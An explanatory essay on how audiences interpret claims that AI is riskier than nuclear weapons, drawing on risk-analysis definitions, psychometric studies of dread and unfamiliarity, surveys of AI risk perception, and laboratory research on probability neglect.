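# How audiences interpret claims that one technology is riskier than another

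## What it means to say that one technology is riskier than another

A risk comparison is any statement that describes the risk of one thing relative to that of another. Regulators, companies and campaigners use such comparisons to explain dangers that most people have no intuitive sense of. In recent years, many have concerned artificial intelligence, often comparing it with nuclear weapons.

On 29 September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that AI is the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near and "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*, *Fortune*). This is a ranking claim, which puts one technology's risk above another's. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety had issued a milder statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that reducing the danger of human extinction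 by AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). This is a parity claim, which puts a technology in the same class as others.

Gates signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which put AI beside nuclear war, and three years later he put AI above nuclear weapons. He may have grown more worried in between, as he was still calling the risks "real but manageable" in July 2023. But the two claims are also about different questions, and a person could hold both at once.

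Speakers who want to reassure people use minimising comparisons, which present a risk as smaller than familiar ones. *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, a chapter of a 1989 report by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gives the example of a claim that living near a nuclear plant for a year carries the same risk as riding an extra three miles in a car. Some comparisons both rank two risks and play one of them down. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who founded the company AMI Labs, has called an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His remark does both, although nuclear war is hardly a familiar risk in the way that driving is.

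### Five meanings of "riskier"

LeCun and Gates seem to contradict each other flatly. They may not, because "riskier" can refer to at least five things:

- The chance of any harm. On this meaning cars are riskier than almost anything else in ordinary life, since somebody dies in one every day.
- Expected deaths, which is the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, added up over all the outcomes.
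- The worst case, meaning how many people the technology could kill if things went as badly as they can.
- How hard the harm is to control: whether anyone can prevent it, contain it or stop it once it has begun.
- How urgently the harm needs attention. A small danger that is growing may deserve action before a large one that is stable.

LeCun was talking about likelihood, while Gates was mostly talking about the worst case. Gates told NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI is powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths, which is a claim about capacity, not probability. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026, Axios) reports that he added that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%". In the same round of interviews, he also talked about control and urgency. He said that governments lack the expertise on AI that they built up around nuclear weapons,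 because AI came out of the private sector, and he put the "imminent risk" of misuse ahead of the longer-term risk that AI systems escape human control. A listener who hears only the line about nuclear weapons can't tell which of these concerns he had in mind.

Researchers who ask the public about risk face the same problem and have to separate the measures. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2014), a study of how Americans regard 100 public risks, used one index for mortality and another for harm.

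### Two technologies in numbers

Suppose technology A kills 1,000 people every year. Technology B kills nobody in most years, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills 100 million. B's expected toll is 100 million divided by 10,000, or 10,000 deaths a year, ten times A's. If the chance of B's disaster is really 1 in a million, its expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year, a tenth of A's. A becomes the riskier of the two by this measure, even though B's worst case is still 100 million deaths.

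| Measure | Technology A | B, at 1 in 10,000 a year | B, at 1 in a million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of any deaths in a given year | Certain | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Chance of any deaths in a century | Certain | About 1% | About 0.01% |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Deaths in the worst year | 1,000 | 100 million | 100 million |

The two technologies tie on expected deaths when the annual chance of B's disaster is 1 in 100,000. Even at 1 in 10,000, where B has a far higher expected toll, there is a 99% chance that B kills nobody in the next hundred years while A kills 100,000. Someone who says "A is the one that will actually kill people" is very probably right, and so is someone who says that B is more dangerous on average.

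*Understanding Hazards and Risks*, another chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 report, uses hurricanes to distinguish hazard from risk. An area that suffers a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as an area that suffers an equally severe one every 20 years, but only a tenth of the risk. Likewise, B is the same hazard in both columns of the table, but its risk differs a hundredfold.

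Comparing technologies by expected deaths takes into account both the probability and the toll of accidents, but Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that this measure discards too much information. They defined a risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They considered the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident as equal whenever the products match.

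Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing risk as a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Suppose technology A is certain to kill 1,000 people, and technology B has a 0.01% chance of killing 100 million. A's curve stays at 100% up to 1,000 deaths and then drops to zero, while B's stays at 0.01% up to 100 million. The curves cross, so neither technology is riskier at every level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick say such risks are not "linearly comparable", meaning that they differ but no one can readily call either one bigger.

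An analyst can still put both technologies on one scale by deciding how bad each level of damage is and averaging, but that decision is a value judgement that can change the answer. Expected deaths gives every death the same weight. Suppose a listener instead thinks a disaster twice as large is more than twice as bad, perhaps because a society can recover from the smaller one and might not from the larger, and scores a disaster with *x* deaths as *x* to the power 1.5. With B's disaster at 1 in a million, A then scores about 32,000 a year and B scores 1 million. B is riskier again, although it looked safer by expected deaths at the same probability. Any power above 1.2 gives this result. People who disagree about A and B may accept every number in the table and differ only on how much worse a larger disaster is.

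The table does not include control or urgency. Kaplan and Garrick expressed control in a rough equation, risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, and illustrated it with an ocean crossing, which is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. As for urgency, suppose B's probability is 1 in a million today and rises tenfold every decade. A has the higher expected toll now, but B's will equal it in ten years and be ten times as high in twenty, so a government might reasonably start work on B first.

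Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios collected estimates that ranged from 10–20% (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy), and Hinton described such figures, presumably including his own, as wild guesses. The estimates also refer to different events. Some people mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Kaplan and Garrick would still have accepted probabilities estimated without frequency data, because they treated probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. On their view, risk therefore depends on what the person assessing it knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe.

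### What a listener has to settle

The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) classes "bigger than another risk" as a qualitative result, whereas a quantitative analysis computes the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios. Nearly all statements by public figures about AI and nuclear weapons are qualitative. To interpret them, a listener has to work out who the speaker is, what they are comparing, on what measure, and for what purpose.

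"AI" and "nuclear weapons" are both loose labels. Gates had in mind people with ill intent who use current AI tools, above all to make biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety was concerned with extinction, and its press release refers to advanced, future systems. The billion deaths in Gates's claim would leave most of humanity alive, so the two claims concern different events. "Nuclear war" could mean one detonation or a full exchange, and it could mean the blasts or the long aftermath. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary on the 2023 statement, argues that equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear launch is a misleadingly simple analogy. Its subtitle likens AI to nuclear winter instead.

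Readers can easily miss the purpose of a comparison, because the same words can serve several. The 2023 sentence is about which problems governments should prioritize. The headline over the press release is about size, and puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". A problem can deserve priority without being as large as the others, because it is neglected or because there is still time to prevent it. Other speakers use the nuclear comparison to recommend a kind of rule. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for regulation of AI akin to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Someone could agree while thinking AI far less deadly than nuclear weapons. Along with his ranking claim, Gates said in October that AI may prove more beneficial than nuclear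 energy, and called on governments to take the lead, as reported in Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026). With that benefit included, his comparison supports steering the technology but gives little support to a ban.

Who is speaking matters because most listeners cannot check the claim. They have to rely on the speaker's credibility, meaning how competent and honest they judge the speaker to be on the matter. An audience may credit a speaker with one of these qualities but not the other. Employees and heads of AI companies know the technology better than almost anyone, but when several of them issued warnings in September 2026, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, questioned their motives. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* (2026), a Norwegian news report, he argues that regulation would keep the American giants in first place by slowing down everyone behind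 them. His objection does not apply to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian professor and one of the most cited scientists in the field, who is quoted in the same report and shares much of the companies' alarm.

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, which can differ from how worried they say they are when asked. A person may believe everything Gates says, tell a pollster that AI frightens them more than nuclear war, and still vote on rents and hospital waiting times. A claim about priority, like the 2023 sentence, is meant to raise an issue's salience, but people can agree that the danger is real without ranking it higher.

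### The National Research Council's position

In *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication held that comparing risks helps people grasp unfamiliar magnitudes but cannot establish which risks are acceptable.

Even helpful risk comparisons can have limitations. The committee examined a published sentence about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The sentence compared the risk to people who live for 20 years with radon above a certain level to the 2% risk of dying in a car accident. Car accidents give readers a familiar reference point, but the sentence does not specify the levels of exposure being compared, leaves out harms short of death, and uses a unit (picocuries per litre) that most people have never encountered.

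The committee was firmer about whether a risk is acceptable. The usual argument is that driving kills about 240 people per million each year and hazard X kills 10 per million, so anyone who accepts driving ought to accept X. The committee called this logic faulty. Household fires kill about a tenth as many people as cars do, but no sensible homeowner ignores a faulty stove for that reason. Acceptability also depends on whether people chose the exposure and how much they dread the consequences. Two hazards with the same death rate can provoke very different reactions if one of them is new, poorly understood or potentially catastrophic.

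Kaplan and Garrick had reached a similar conclusion from decision theory. They wrote that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only in return for some benefit, and not even then if the same benefit is available more safely. Ranking A and B by risk therefore doesn't determine whether either is acceptable. If A heats every home in the country and has no substitute, its 1,000 deaths a year may be tolerable. If a cheap valve would eliminate B's disaster, running B without the valve is indefensible, even at a probability of 1 in a million and an expected toll of 100.

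The committee acknowledged that parts of its advice rested on thin evidence. It printed examples of good and bad risk ladders (charts that arrange hazards from low to high) but noted that researchers had not tested all of their features. It also warned that comparing a risk with much larger ones can look like an attempt to trivialise it. It most trusted modest comparisons, between the same hazard at different times or between different ways of achieving the same purpose. Comparing coal with nuclear power as a source of electricity fits that description, but comparing AI with nuclear weapons does not, because their purposes and consequences differ and only nuclear weapons have a public record of use in war.

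## How people rate technologies on dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists had been asking people to rate hazards for about a decade by 1989, when a National Research Council committee wrote that hazards with equal death rates can provoke very different reactions. In this research tradition, called the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

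Research on how people rate the risks of technologies grew out of the dispute over nuclear power. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used historical statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts for a given benefit, and concluded that people tolerate more risk in activities they choose than in ones they don't. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, calls Starr's article a "good bad" paper because it opened up a field and had flaws obvious enough to make others want to improve on it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly instead of relying on historical statistics.

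### From a questionnaire to a map

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study almost word for word with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Their paper explains the method and shows how well the 1978 results have held up.

In the 1978 study, researchers chose 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, swimming and food colouring. The 76 participants were members of the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. One group ranked the items by risk of dying, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. The other group did the same for benefits to society.

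Everyone then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales, and the researchers averaged the answers. These are the 2013 averages for three of the hazards:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed harm (7) | 4.39 | 5.74 | 2.23 |
| People at risk know it precisely (1) or not at all (7) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.14 |
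| Science knows it precisely (1) or not at all (7) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 |
| Kills people singly (1) or in large numbers at once (7) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 |
| People can think of it calmly (1) or feel gut dread (7) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| A mishap is certain not to kill (1) or certain to kill (7) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 |

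X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, and the raters thought scientists understood them about equally well. They saw the harm from X-rays as more delayed. But they gave nuclear power a 6 for killing many people at once and X-rays a 2, and they rated nuclear power nearly three points higher on gut-level dread.

Each hazard has nine ratings, which are too many to plot on a graph, and the ratings overlap. Across the 30 hazards, for example, ratings of how well scientists know a risk had a correlation of 0.85 with ratings of how well the people exposed to it know it. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with a few weighted sums, called factors, whose weights are chosen to capture as much of the variation among hazards as possible.

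A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, and its square is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In 2013 the control scale had a loading of −0.88 on one factor, so that factor accounts for 77% (0.88 squared) of the differences in how controllable the hazards seemed. The squared loadings of all nine scales on that factor add up to 3.31, an average of 0.37, so it accounts for 37% of all the variation. The other main factor accounts for a further 47%.

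Each hazard then gets a position on each factor:

position = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉*z*₉

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between the hazard's average rating on a scale and the average for all 30 hazards, and *w* is the weight that the analysis gives to the scale. Nuclear power scored 5.97 for catastrophe, where the mean was 3.19 and the standard deviation 1.13, so its *z* is about 2.5. Plotting the hazards' positions on two axes produces the map the method is known for.

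Slovic named the two axes dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines potential for catastrophe, lack of control, fatal consequences and a gut feeling of horror. Unknown risk combines novelty, invisibility, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding. His article *Perception of risk* (1987), in *Science*, extended the map to 81 hazards and 18 scales, and most later work uses its terms.

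### Nuclear power, and why experts rated it lower

In 1978 people rated nuclear power higher than nearly all the other hazards on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk but was still extreme on dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest reasons for some of the shifts they found, such as new regulation and greater familiarity, but they had too few participants to test them. The overall order of perceived risk changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, even though they came from quite different groups of people 35 years apart.

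In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein also asked students, members of a local club and professional risk assessors to rate the 30 hazards. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the club members ranked it eighth. The risk assessors rated it much lower than any lay group did, but rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power higher.

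The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. They could be predicted almost perfectly by combining dread, how likely a mishap was to kill, and people's own guesses about deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

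Respondents' guesses about deaths in a disastrous year explain much of the disagreement over nuclear power. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. These figures are not fully comparable, since "prompt" leaves out later cancers that respondents may have counted. Still, the lay groups were giving weight to the worst case, while the experts' ratings were close to expected deaths.

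Sjöberg doubts that the risk assessors deserve to be called experts, because they were a very small group and he finds it incredible that the same few people had expert knowledge of everything on the list. When he and others later studied specialists in particular fields, the specialists' judgements had much the same structure as the public's, and the level of their ratings differed only in their own fields. Nuclear specialists rated nuclear power far less risky than the public did, but rated radon, which they had no responsibility for, just as the public did. Food specialists showed a similar pattern. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes that experts see drastically smaller risks where they are responsible for managing them. That could reflect superior knowledge or professional loyalty, and ratings alone can't separate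 the two.

### Putting AI on the map

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied nearly the same nine scales to seven digital hazards. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. Each hazard has a rating for overall risk and average scores for dread and unknown risk, all from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
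| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard, but respondents rated only browsing the internet as less risky overall. This is partly because four of the other hazards are crimes or malicious software, which have no benefit for the victim, whereas the questionnaire defined generative AI as a tool for making text, images and video and gave ChatGPT as an example.

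Unfamiliarity does little to make things feel risky. Among the Italian workers, those who found generative AI more dreadful also rated it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unknown it seemed made no difference (−0.05). In Fox-Glassman and Weber's average ratings for 30 hazards, perceived risk rose with dread and fell with unknown risk, by about the same amount. Smoking, handguns and firefighting were rated as high-risk, though the ways they kill are well known. Sjöberg also concludes that novelty matters little. This research therefore gives weak support to the common explanation that people fear AI because it is new. If they rate it as very risky, dread is the likelier reason.

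Studies that rate AI and nuclear technology on the same nine scales are hard to find. The questionnaire in *Appendix B* of GovAI's January 2019 US survey report lists both weapons of mass destruction and harmful consequences of AI as global risks, but that doesn't show how dreadful or unfamiliar people find either one.

Combining two studies allows a rough comparison of nuclear power and generative AI. Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings of nuclear power, grouped and averaged the way Carbone and colleagues grouped theirs, come to about 5.6 for dread and 3.7 for unknown risk. Generative AI scored 4.4 and 4.5. On these figures, nuclear power is clearly more dreaded and AI more unfamiliar. However, the ratings come from different countries, twelve years apart, and one of the dread questions differs, because the Italians rated how many people are exposed and the Americans how many die at once. People's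 ratings of a hazard also depend partly on what else is on the list. The 1978 list contains nuclear power stations, not nuclear weapons, and the Italian list contains ChatGPT, not the advanced systems that the Center for AI Safety's signatories had in mind.

People may not associate a single level of dread and unfamiliarity with AI as a whole. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, started with 95 applications of AI, kept the best known, and asked participants to rate them for social risk and social value. The applications fell into six clusters. Participants rated the medical cluster, which included assisted surgery, as the riskiest, which surprised the researchers. Because the study kept only familiar applications, it could not identify dangers that people see in unfamiliar ones. When a speaker says that "AI" is riskier than something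 else, some listeners will think of a robot surgeon and others of a film recommendation.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the German researchers Brauner, Glawe and colleagues split AI up further, into 71 short statements about what it might do within ten years, from "AI raises living standards" to seeing humans as a threat. Each of 1,100 people rated a random 15 statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. People rated many of the scenarios as likely, risky and not very useful. Risk and usefulness together explained 96.4% of the variation in value across the 71 statements, and usefulness was the stronger predictor. Likelihood was not significantly related to value.

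The question behind that last result asked how good or bad each development would be "should it come true", so anyone who followed the instruction would have set its likelihood aside. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore probability. Psychologists use the term "probability neglect" for giving little weight to likelihood when an outcome stirs strong feeling, but they have tested it by other means.

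A companion study, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI. The academics thought the scenarios more likely to happen, less risky and more useful. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgements, and a third as much in the academics'. Sjöberg would expect this pattern from specialists judging their own field. Listeners get a different picture from the news, where the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who build it. The academics' average is weak evidence of their views on extinction, since the scenarios ranged over art, jobs and health care.

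### Averages and individuals

Almost every result so far is based on averages across people. Sjöberg's best-known objection is that averaging makes the dimensions seem to explain much more than they do. He reports that they explain about 20% of the variation in perceived risk when analysts use each person's own answers, compared with the 60% or more claimed in studies of averages.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose ratings of riskiness vary for three reasons. Differences in dread between hazards contribute a variance of 1, other differences between hazards add 0.5, and differences between raters, along with some careless answering, add 3.5. Dread then accounts for 1/5, or 20%, of the variance in individual answers. If the ratings of 70 people are averaged for each hazard, their personal differences mostly cancel out. The 3.5 shrinks to 3.5/70, or 0.05, and dread accounts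 for 1/1.55, or 65%, of the variance in the averages, even though the individual answers are the same. The 96.4% in the German survey is this kind of result, because it describes 71 averages.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging ratings across people inflates the relationships between perceived risk and factors such as dread and unfamiliarity. But they point out that most researchers who stopped averaging also changed the question, from why nuclear power scores higher than bicycles to why one person gives nuclear power a higher score than another person does. Either change could explain the drop in explanatory power. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reports that the usual factors explain individuals' ratings better than researchers had thought.

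A campaigner who wants to know how a whole country will interpret a comparison can use averages, because personal differences also cancel out across a population. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone trying to persuade a single minister.

People also differ widely in how they perceive AI risk. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used answers to nine questions about AI to sort 5,255 US adults into four groups: Concerned Pragmatists (43%), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (18%) and AI Ambivalent (11%). The groups that worried more about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their community as worse problems. This suggests that some people see more risk everywhere, so a high score for AI may not mean that they rank it above other risks. For example, someone who gives AI a 7 may also give nuclear war a 7 and traffic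 a 6.

Another objection is that two dimensions may not always be enough. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, covers American opinion on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatal consequences always grouped together, as did the two questions about what the public and scientists know. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four subjects.

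The core of both dimensions, dread and unknown risk, held up. The two scales that strayed, control and voluntariness, had also moved before. In the 1978 analysis, both belonged mainly to unknown risk. In 2013, control belonged firmly to dread, and voluntariness was split evenly between the two dimensions. It would be reasonable to treat control as a separate quality. This matters for claims about AI because many of the people who call AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons are worried about losing control of it, and a single dread score can't show whether listeners share that worry.

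Sjöberg has two further criticisms that are harder to answer. First, he argues that the original scales left out a quality he calls Tampering with Nature, which in some data explains what dread had seemed to explain. Second, researchers in this tradition tend to write as if dread makes people see a technology as risky, but people may well dread a technology because they have decided it is dangerous. Correlations between ratings can't show which causes which. If Sjöberg is right, describing AI in language that evokes more dread would not make it seem riskier to someone who isn't already convinced of the danger.

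There is some experimental evidence on this, but only for nuclear power. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported more nuclear power when they saw only figures for its calculated risk and did not know what the technology was. Knowing the name evidently lowered support, but it is hard to say whether this was because of dread or because people believed the official figures were too low.

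### What to expect of a comparison

These ratings suggest that people will resist a comparison when the two hazards differ on the qualities they care about, even if they accept the numbers. The studies didn't test this prediction, because none of the raters heard a speaker compare two hazards.

The comparison between living near a nuclear plant and driving a few extra miles is meant to make the nuclear risk seem small. In the 2013 ratings, nuclear power and motor vehicles are more than two points apart on gut dread, control, delay and voluntariness. They differ least, by 0.3 points, on how well science knows the risk. A speaker who cites death rates is adding scientific information, but scientific knowledge is the one thing the audience already believed was roughly equal. Sjöberg describes an early attempt at this in the 1960s, when a researcher named Sowby compared smoking with living close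 to a nuclear plant. The approach fell into disrepute, he thinks because it was useless with people whose idea of the risk differed from the experts'. A 1988 ranking of comparisons, written for managers of chemical plants, also put comparisons between unrelated hazards at the bottom.

Comparisons can also fail when listeners see one technology as a risk mainly to other people and the other as a risk to themselves as well. Sjöberg found that Swedes in 1999 saw the risks of information technology as mainly a problem for others. People tend to think about smoking and drinking the same way, but they see nuclear power as about equally risky to themselves and everyone else. Most of the Italian workers also thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than comparable people. If people also see AI as mainly a risk to others, a listener could agree that it is a greater danger to society than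 nuclear power and still feel personally safer with it.

People can also agree on how large a risk is without demanding action. In 1978 the League members wanted the biggest safety improvements for the hazards they rated riskiest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link between the two in 2013. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet on average judged the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer, even though they rated them well below handguns in risk.

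People who picture a chatbot will probably be the most resistant to a claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On the rough figures above, chatbots rate far below even a nuclear power station on dread, and their greater unfamiliarity does little to make up the difference. People will probably accept the claim more readily if the speaker names a use of AI that could kill very large numbers of people at once and that nobody could stop, such as creating the engineered pandemics that worried Gates, because AI would then share the qualities that make nuclear weapons frightening.

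## Laboratory studies of how feeling crowds out probability

Ratings show that people dread nuclear power, but they don't show whether someone who dreads a disaster would worry less if it became a hundred times less likely. To find out, researchers have to state the odds, vary them and see whether people's responses change. Most of these studies have used electric shocks, cancer and drug side effects rather than catastrophes.

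In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named people's tendency to discount the odds when an outcome stirs strong emotion. In his view, large differences in probability usually do matter to people, but much less than standard decision theory predicts.

Neglecting a probability is different from overestimating it. Someone who thinks a nearby reactor has a 1 in 100 chance of melting down this year, when the real chance is 1 in a million, is overestimating the risk, and the correct figure should reassure them. A neighbour who accepts the figure of 1 in a million but is as frightened as they would be at 1 in 100 is neglecting probability, and more statistics won't help them much. Overestimates often come from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid image can cause both overestimation and neglect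 at once, and Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to know which is driving behaviour.

Neglecting probability can also make people too calm. In insurance experiments that he describes, people offered to pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below a certain threshold, but much more than the expected loss once the risk was above it. In another study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt after hearing that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Two trips a day for 50 years would bring that chance to nearly 1%. Whether people take a rare catastrophe seriously may therefore depend on the period a speaker chooses. For example, the chance of technology B's disaster in the first section was 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century.

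### What people pay to avoid a shock

The best-known experiment is by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment with some chance of a painful but not dangerous electric shock, or some chance of a $20 penalty, and to say what they would pay to get out of it. Each person heard only one probability. These are the median answers, as Sunstein reports them:

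| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid a $20 penalty | To avoid the shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the outcome was nearly certain, people would pay more to avoid the penalty than the shock. When the chance was 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the penalty. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, then by expected value avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, but people offered seventy times that.

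Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that probability still matters when outcomes are emotional, but that people become more sensitive to the steps from impossible to possible and from nearly certain to certain, and less sensitive to changes in between. If that holds for catastrophes, convincing an audience that AI could kill a billion people would produce most of the concern, and raising their estimate of the probability from 1% to 10% would add little.

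Another possible explanation is that people judged the shock by feel because they couldn't calculate an answer. Anyone can work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents, but there is no similar calculation for a shock. Unfamiliarity with percentages can't be the whole explanation, because each person in the money group also heard only one probability.

### How well the finding has held up

In the same paper's experiment on pleasant outcomes, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, compared with 70% when the chance of winning was only 1%. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of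 replications, lists this failure as the only replication attempt. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, so its result still stands, but the theory behind it failed a much larger test.

*A shocking experiment* also gave the theory little support. People chose between gambles on real electric shocks, and they weighted the probabilities much as people had in earlier studies. If shocks were especially likely to crowd out probability, the weights should have been different.

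In an experiment on arsenic in drinking water, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. For some of them, the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain wording, the tenfold higher risk raised the average amount they would pay from $71 to $194, an increase of 173%. With the gruesome wording, it rose from $133 to $241, or 81%. Both increases are far short of tenfold, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that people underreact to probability in general than that emotion makes them underreact more.

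The strongest support comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014). Students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that had different side effects with different probabilities, and between pairs of gambles in which each side effect was replaced by a loss of the amount that student had named for it.

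A student might pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so the student should choose B if they weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but A if they look only at the worst possible outcome, since they would pay less to avoid fever.

In the first study, 60% of the 40 students made their money choices as though they were multiplying outcomes by their probabilities, and 5% as though they were comparing worst outcomes. When the same students chose between drugs, 30% fitted the multiplying rule and 45% the worst-outcome rule. In a later study of 96 students, the share following the worst-outcome rule rose from 21% for money to 76% for drugs.

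In that later study, Pachur and colleagues hid the information behind boxes on a screen and counted clicks. Students opened the probability boxes about 5.5 times per choice when money was at stake and still opened them about 4 times when side effects were. The researchers also found that a model in which people use probabilities but treat the middling ones as much alike explained the drug choices about as well as a model in which people disregard probabilities completely. All the choices were hypothetical. The losses were numbers while the side effects were words, so the objection about arithmetic applies here too.

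### Feeling as a way of judging risk

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) offered a general account of why people's feelings about a risk can differ from their estimates of its odds. Most theories of choice assume that people estimate how likely and how desirable each outcome is and combine the two. Such theories can accommodate anticipated emotions, the feelings someone expects to have once the outcome arrives, because expected regret is just another consequence to weigh. Loewenstein and colleagues pointed to anticipatory emotions, which people feel while thinking about the risk. Fear of this kind can affect a decision directly, whatever the person's estimate of the odds.

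In experiments on bodily arousal, the stated strength of a shock affects how aroused people become while waiting for it, but its probability does not. In one study of risky investments, described by Sunstein, people lowered the price they would pay as losses became more likely, yet reported about the same amount of worry. Someone who hears that an AI catastrophe is unlikely might likewise stay just as anxious while seeing less reason to do anything. This is one way that worry about AI could coexist with the low priority it gets in polls.

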